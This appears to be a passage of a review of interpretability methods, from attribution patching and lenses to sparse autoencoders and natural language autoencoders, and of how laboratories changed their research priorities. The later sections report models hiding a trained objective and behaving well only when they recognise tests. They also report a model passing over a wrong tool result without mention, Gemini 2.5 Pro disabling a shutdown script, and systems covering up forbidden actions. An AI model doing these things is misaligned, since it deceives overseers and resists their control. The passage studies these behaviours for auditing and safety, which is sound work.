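Researchers who study neurons or SAE latents also need to know which ones affect a given output. Patching tests one component at a time, which soon becomes impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP\** that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers went back to gradients, relevance propagation and attention weights to save time and to see what passes between components.

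### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of many patches at once. Let a be a component's activation in the run under study, a′ its activation in the other run, and L(a) the score that measures the behaviour, such as the model's preference for one name over another. A Taylor expansion around a gives

L(a′) = L(a) + (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a)

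A real patch measures L(a′) − L(a). Attribution patching drops the higher powers:

estimated effect = (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a

Two forward passes supply a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients.

The attribution patching formula is essentially gradient times input, with a second prompt in place of the black image. In saliency maps, multiplying by the input left black regions blank whatever the network had learned. Attribution patching also gives zero wherever the activations a′ and a are equal, but that zero is correct because a patch that changes nothing has no effect. Researchers can also run the real patch on some components and compare the results with the estimates, a check that saliency maps never had.

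In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made this comparison for the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about double their size. Even so, the method recovered previously published circuits better overall than ACDC, a slower program that uses real patches. Syed and colleagues warned that these published circuits are imperfect too.

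### Saturation and its repair

Saturation is also a problem for attribution patching, as it was for saliency maps. Suppose the score L rises from 0 to 1 as a component's activation a rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If a is 2 in the run under study and 0 in the other run, actually replacing the 2 with 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in activation by the gradient at a = 2, which is zero, so it estimates an effect of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and misses the component.

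Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the repair from integrated gradients. They blend the word vectors of the two prompts in m steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L/∂a at blend k, for k = 1 to m

They found that five steps were enough. If the activation in the example follows the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true −1. In a full network, more steps would not make the estimate exact, because a blend changes every component at once, while a patch changes only one.

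The repair also makes it possible to use KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient in the unpatched run is zero for every component. Using the blends avoids this problem.

Hanna and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks with GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections. On every task, the integrated-gradients scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching, and the plain scores had a lower correlation. But the integrated version's errors were not consistently smaller, and the plain version matched the ranking from real patching better over all connections. The integrated version matched it better only for the few dozen most important connections, which matter most for a circuit.

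They then tested whether each circuit could still do the task when all activations outside it were corrupted. On verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), circuits found by plain attribution patching failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because the method underestimated the importance of the connection from the word vectors to the first MLP. The integrated version avoided this problem. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from both versions levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when scored by preference for the right name, while circuits based on real patches quickly passed 80%.

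Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention explains why attribution patching misses many components. If an attention head scores one word 7 points higher than another, the softmax gives the first word 99.9% of the attention between the two. A patch that swaps the two scores moves nearly all of that attention to the second word, but the gradient predicts a shift of only about 1.3 percentage points. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it.

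Kramár and colleagues also found that gradient estimates can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a patch changes the score by 10 directly and by −9 through later layers, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.1. Such cancellation could occur when later layers compensate for a change, as McGrath and colleagues had observed. To find these components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They use all these scores only to decide which components to patch first, and they test random groups of the remaining components for effects they may have missed.

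The integrated version has become a common choice. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes it as a baseline, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to measure how consistent circuits are. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that it still needs a matching corrupted version of every prompt.

### Relevance propagation as a better estimate

A more radical repair replaces the gradient itself. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, multiply the activation difference by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. For linear layers they use the basic rule, which agrees with the ordinary gradient. They change the backward pass in up to three other places:

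- **Normalisation.** Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size. Dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and making the vector longer changes nothing, so gradient times input adds up to zero for each output. Treating the length as the constant 5 restores the full 0.6 and 0.8.
- **Activation functions.** Smooth relatives of the ReLU multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. The rule holds this factor constant.
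- **Gates.** Some MLPs multiply two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, gradient times input credits each with 6, for a total of 12, although the product is 6. The rule gives each half.

The table shows the correlation with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, for four of the eight models tested.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: relevance | MLPs: gradient | MLPs: relevance | Attention: gradient | Attention: relevance |
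|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

Relevance was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. It was least accurate on the largest, Qwen2 7B, which is a concern for a method meant to save time on large models. The coefficients are no longer derivatives, so no Taylor expansion justifies them, and the evidence for them comes from measurements on one task. On verb agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared circuits instead of individual effects. The circuits found with relevance worked about as well as those found with ten-step integrated gradients and took less computation.

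Sixt and colleagues' theorem about positive-only rules does not apply here, because the basic rule keeps negative contributions.

### Reading a layer through averaged Jacobians

Gradients also gave researchers a way to read activations as words. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix directly to an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that gives the effect of each number in one vector on each number in another. The J-lens averages the Jacobians from a layer to the final layer over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards:

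J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

word scores = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its output matrix. Suppose W_U scores "web" by the first of the activation's two numbers and "spider" by the second, but the later layers on average swap them. For the activation (1, 3), the logit lens ranks "spider" first, while the J-lens turns the activation into (3, 1) and correctly ranks "web" first.

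The J-lens averages over unrelated texts, whereas SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of one image. The J-lens therefore captures an activation's general tendency to lead to a word but loses effects specific to one prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly by intervention. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These changed answers are stronger evidence than making the model say "ant" would be, because lens directions promote their own words by construction.

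The swaps alone do not show that other directions matter less, so the researchers built a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, from the average activation on prompts that implied the concept. They then split this direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

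However, a model may be using a concept even when the word for it does not appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions that represent line length had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared and the swaps changed the answer. The model was using the length in both cases. An auditor who took a word's absence from the lens as proof that the model was not using the concept would repeat the mistake that Pruthi and colleagues exposed with attention weights. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts.

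*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts that the lens finds something significant, whether or not it resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness. But the lens's advantage may depend on the model. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* could not reproduce that advantage on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

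### The R-lens and the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the lens could read, or errors build up as the gradient passes back through the network. In *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, Blank and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility by adding the three relevance rules from *RelP* to the backward pass. This leaves the model's own computation unchanged, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also notes.

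The test used prompts with a known unspoken word, such as the correct spelling of a typo or the rhyme for a couplet, and checked whether that word was among the lens's top ten words. The R-lens found the word more often than the J-lens in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested, and its lead grew with model size. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the J-lens showed it only at layer 14.

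An early readout of "Japan" might reflect an association with sushi that the model never uses, so Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the unspoken word on 30 questions. Removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing J-lens directions on nearly all models, with exceptions when they removed directions only from the early layers of two smaller models. This supports the R-lens, but 30 questions is a small test, and removing a direction that carries more of the activation will lower accuracy more, whatever the direction represents. They also count it in the R-lens's favour that its early readouts contain fewer meaningless tokens, though this tests how plausible the readouts look.

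The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced in October, keeps the relevance rules and changes the averaging. Some positions in a text produce very noisy Jacobians, which the J-lens weights as heavily as the rest. The new lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

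*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the weights are trained so that the lens shows the right intermediate word on labelled questions. For example, it should show "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate words more reliably than either of the other lenses, but they present this as an informal update. Training the lens on labels raises Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe may learn the task itself. The risk is much smaller here because training fits only eight numbers per layer, far too few to memorise a vocabulary. However, the labels do give the new lens an advantage in tests that resemble its training questions.

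### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention weights found a more limited use in circuit analysis. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, divided each attention head into two parts that researchers can study separately. If xᵢ is the vector at the position that receives information and xⱼ the vector at another position, then

score = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ

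contribution = αᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ

An attention head uses the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to compute queries, keys and values, and its final step is to multiply by W_O. The product of W_Q and W_K determines which positions the head attends to, and the product of W_V and W_O determines what it copies from them. An attention map shows only the weights αᵢⱼ, so it leaves out what the head copies and why it attends to those positions.

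Induction heads show how the parts work together. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later reaches "Ada" again:

1. A head in an earlier layer looks one position back at every word. At "Quill", it adds the information that the previous word was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "the previous word was Ada", so the head looks at "Quill".
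3. The copying part raises the score of "Quill" as the next word.

Jain and Wallace had suspected that the mixing of information between words makes attention weights misleading. This circuit depends on that mixing, because the induction head finds "Quill" only by using what the earlier head stored there. The mixing is no longer misleading when the explanation includes the earlier head.

The evidence for induction heads includes ablation as well as attention patterns. When researchers at Anthropic switched these heads off in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, the evidence linking the heads to this ability was mostly correlational.

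### Learning how far to trust each head

Circuit analysis takes one head at a time, but many users only want to know which part of a document led to an answer. Averaging attention over all heads can be very inaccurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), instead learn a coefficient θ for every head:

influence of token j = θ₁α₁(j) + θ₂α₂(j) + …

To fit the coefficients, they delete random sets of tokens from many training examples and measure how the model's output changes. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Paris" and 0.1 on "the", while another puts 0.2 and 0.8. The plain average is 0.55 for "Paris" and 0.45 for "the". If only the first head's attention predicts how deletions change the output, the coefficients become 1 and 0, and the scores become 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "the".

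The results were about as reliable as those of methods that delete tokens separately for every example, and took a fraction of the computation. Using the scores to remove unimportant passages also improved the models' answers to questions about documents. The attention weights now serve as inputs to a predictor, and the deletions provide the evidence that the 2019 debate lacked. Each head has the same coefficient in every text, so the method can give wrong scores when a head matters only in some texts.

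### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) combined sparse dictionaries with linear attribution in *Circuit Tracing*. The latents come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

For each prompt, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Every path from one latent to the next is then linear:

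contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight of the paths from s to t

If a latent has strength 2 and its paths to another latent have a total weight of 0.45, it contributes 0.9 to the second latent's input. This is gradient times input again, but the formula is exact for the replacement model because nothing on these paths can saturate. The graph links latents by their contributions and leaves out the weak ones.

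An exact account of the replacement model can still be wrong about the original model, so the researchers also intervened on the original. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents' activity with that of California latents, the model answered "Sacramento".

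Much of the computation remains unexplained. Without error terms, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Holding attention constant also prevents the graph from explaining why a head attends to a particular word, however accurate the transcoders are. In the "Ada Quill" example, the graph would show information moving from "Quill" to the prediction, but not why the head attended to "Quill". Anthropic researchers addressed this later in 2025 by breaking down the attention scores as well. A score is the dot product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position. In this example, the largest term should pair "this word is Ada" with "the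 previous word was Ada". The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other positions too, so explaining one score does not fully explain where the head attends.

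## What laboratories kept, dropped and built, 2025 and 2026

Researchers went on using SAEs after Google DeepMind's team deprioritized basic work on them in March 2025, but mostly for the narrower purpose of finding concepts that nobody had named in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend this use in *Position* by distinguishing tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce one as output. Detecting, steering and unlearning start from a named concept, and SAEs had lost to simpler methods on these tasks. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at tasks where the concept is the answer, such as finding out what makes people click on certain headlines or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

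A researcher may be familiar with the concept of surprise without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts to compare with the click counts.

### SAEs as discovery tools

Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested, fits this distinction. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because it often recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. The rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, SAEs did not beat this simple method. Peng and colleagues would expect that result, because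 the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The 8% figure is less certain, because the subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, though DeepMind doubts it.

One of DeepMind's own projects is a better example of discovery. Researchers studying why models invent facts came across latents that tracked whether a model could recall facts about the person or thing named in a prompt. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer where it would normally have output "I don't know", or output "I don't know" in response to an easy question. The search for the latents did not involve refusals, so this effect is good evidence that the model uses them. Now that researchers have identified the concept, they could probably study it without an SAE, using a labelled set of known and unknown names.

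In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a hidden-objective test that looked like the strongest case for SAEs. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). One bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide its reason. Researchers who did not know the objective then tried to uncover it, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. But DeepMind points out that the researchers could search data that included the invented documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

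Later experiments support this doubt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that automated auditors in earlier Anthropic work succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. In their own version of the test, SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help, because they had latents for single biases, such as the one for chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. Plain text search did well when the auditor could search only the pretraining data, often finding the Oxford documents almost at once. The test was a discovery task, since the auditors did not know the connecting idea in advance.

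SAEs can also describe collections of text. A second Google DeepMind article cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who ran several chatbots' answers through an open model and applied SAEs to its activations. They found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. Because the latents describe the answers rather than the chatbot that wrote them, it hardly matters whether they match any network's own concepts. The simpler alternative is to have a language model read the texts. DeepMind did this with training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro and found evaluation awareness and signs of frustration, so any claim that SAEs are useful for this kind of task needs a comparison with that method.

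Neither laboratory dropped SAEs entirely. DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection, three weeks after *A Pragmatic Vision*. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keep the SAE's goal of reconstruction but replace its dictionary with ordinary sentences:

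1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers take its activation h at one position, usually from a middle or later layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer writes a description of at most about 500 tokens.
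3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description. It has just the layers up to the one that h came from, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error has no usable gradient with respect to the verbalizer's choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that give lower error more likely.

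The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the description to make sense to people. An unprepared verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these summaries, which alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's language from drifting too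 far.

### Confirmed readings and invented details

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases that the researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's only obvious clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English without their answers, and then found such training data.

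In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return a wrong answer, 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Attribution graphs supported this, and showed that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

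The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. Replacing the model's activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

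A second edit is more convincing because it did not name the new answer. A hidden instruction rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

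NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. The descriptions for the rhyme included a quoted line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt, and a description for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than isolated ones. Readers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking this way, so nobody knows whether those are wrong as often.

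### Hidden motives and suspected tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used NLAs on the model with the hidden objective. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

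That is a real improvement, but the agent still failed in most runs. NLAs also helped when the agent could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data, where text search was enough. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours tools that produce such evidence.

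It is also unclear how much the successful descriptions depended on the activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held traces of the Oxford documents. It might have named reward-model biases from those traces, with the activation as little more than a cue. This may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation contains. One result suggests that the activation did contribute. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned single biases but not reward models, and earlier researchers had found no latents for reward-model bias in later layers either.

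Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express. The researchers sampled 50 random positions from each response and counted the model as aware if even one description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding. It never voiced suspicion in the destructive-action tests. The figure for ordinary use of Claude was below 1%.

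These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, 22% of transcripts would count as showing awareness. Comparisons that use the same rule are more informative. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. On all eleven evaluations with more realistic prompts, it fell or stayed the same. The measure can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also work.

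### What reconstruction shows for an NLA

SAEs can reconstruct well while missing most of the true features. Good reconstruction by an NLA shows that the description carries information the reconstructor can use, but that information may differ from what a person takes the description to mean. For example, in early runs without the training on summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores rose.

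Most of the information in the finished NLAs' descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, descriptions also became more informative with training, although some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on one test for Opus 4.6).

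The rate of false claims stayed about the same even as reconstruction improved. This may be partly because a false claim can help the reconstructor. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still points it towards Korean history. Deleting false claims of this kind worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, but less than deleting true claims. The reconstruction score is also a poor guide for comparing models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of the five tests.

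A deeper problem is that the reconstructor is built from the target model's own layers, so a good summary of the original passage should produce a similar activation even if it says nothing about how the model was using the passage. The descriptions do sometimes quote the passage word for word. Good reconstruction is therefore no better evidence of a faithful explanation for NLAs than it was for SAEs. NLAs are also harder to check in one respect. Researchers can remove an SAE latent or compare it across texts because it is a fixed direction, but nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular sentence.

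NLAs also require a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. For continuous monitoring, DeepMind recommends linear probes, which reuse activations the model has already computed.

### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to problems it considers important for the safety of very advanced AI. Researchers pick a "proxy task", which lets them measure progress towards the larger goal on today's models, and first try the methods that take the least effort.

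Some of the team's reasons come from disappointment with methods. SAEs leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing, and larger dictionaries keep revealing concepts that smaller ones left in that error. Backup components, such as those McGrath and colleagues found, make interventions hard to interpret. The team also regrets judging SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity for so long. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says he learned little in the first half of 2024 as a result.

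Other reasons come from changes in the models, which now recognise tests and cheat on tasks, giving researchers behaviour worth explaining. They also write long chains of reasoning and act over many steps, which most existing techniques handle poorly. DeepMind's example of the new approach involves Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers didn't need to examine its activations. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it to put shutdown first, it always complied.

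People who favour more ambitious research objected to how such tasks steer the field. One commenter argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that asking for practical results within ten years discourages such work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that research on a model's internals takes more resources than the black-box methods it competes with, so only work that beats a baseline will survive, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It counts NLAs as a failure by both standards, since nobody can trace their descriptions and the verbalizer's output can be made up.

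DeepMind accepts part of this. Its team members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, and the team thinks some people should do it. But it believes that such work is already more common than its value justifies, and wants researchers to show that ambitious methods, too, work on tasks. The tasks need not be narrow. Finding a planted objective and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour both test understanding fairly directly.

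### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the previous year the team moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

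Lindsey first cites new needs, whereas DeepMind had cited both disappointing methods and new opportunities. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful for this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings weaken the case for relying on written reasoning, the method that worked for DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lindsey concludes that tools that inspect activations directly have become more urgent.

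### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire still pursues the older aim of understanding the network's own mechanisms, but without a learned dictionary. Cammarata proposes studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running the experiments on a large scale. On this view, researchers who train an SAE are studying an approximation of the network when they could study the network itself.

Some work with neurons also meets the demand for practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models by comparing their neurons with those of the original models. They also found that most unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

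OpenAI's position is less clear. A few days after DeepMind published its vision, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team argued for keeping the more ambitious goal, but said this was a personal opinion. In late 2026 OpenAI talked with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
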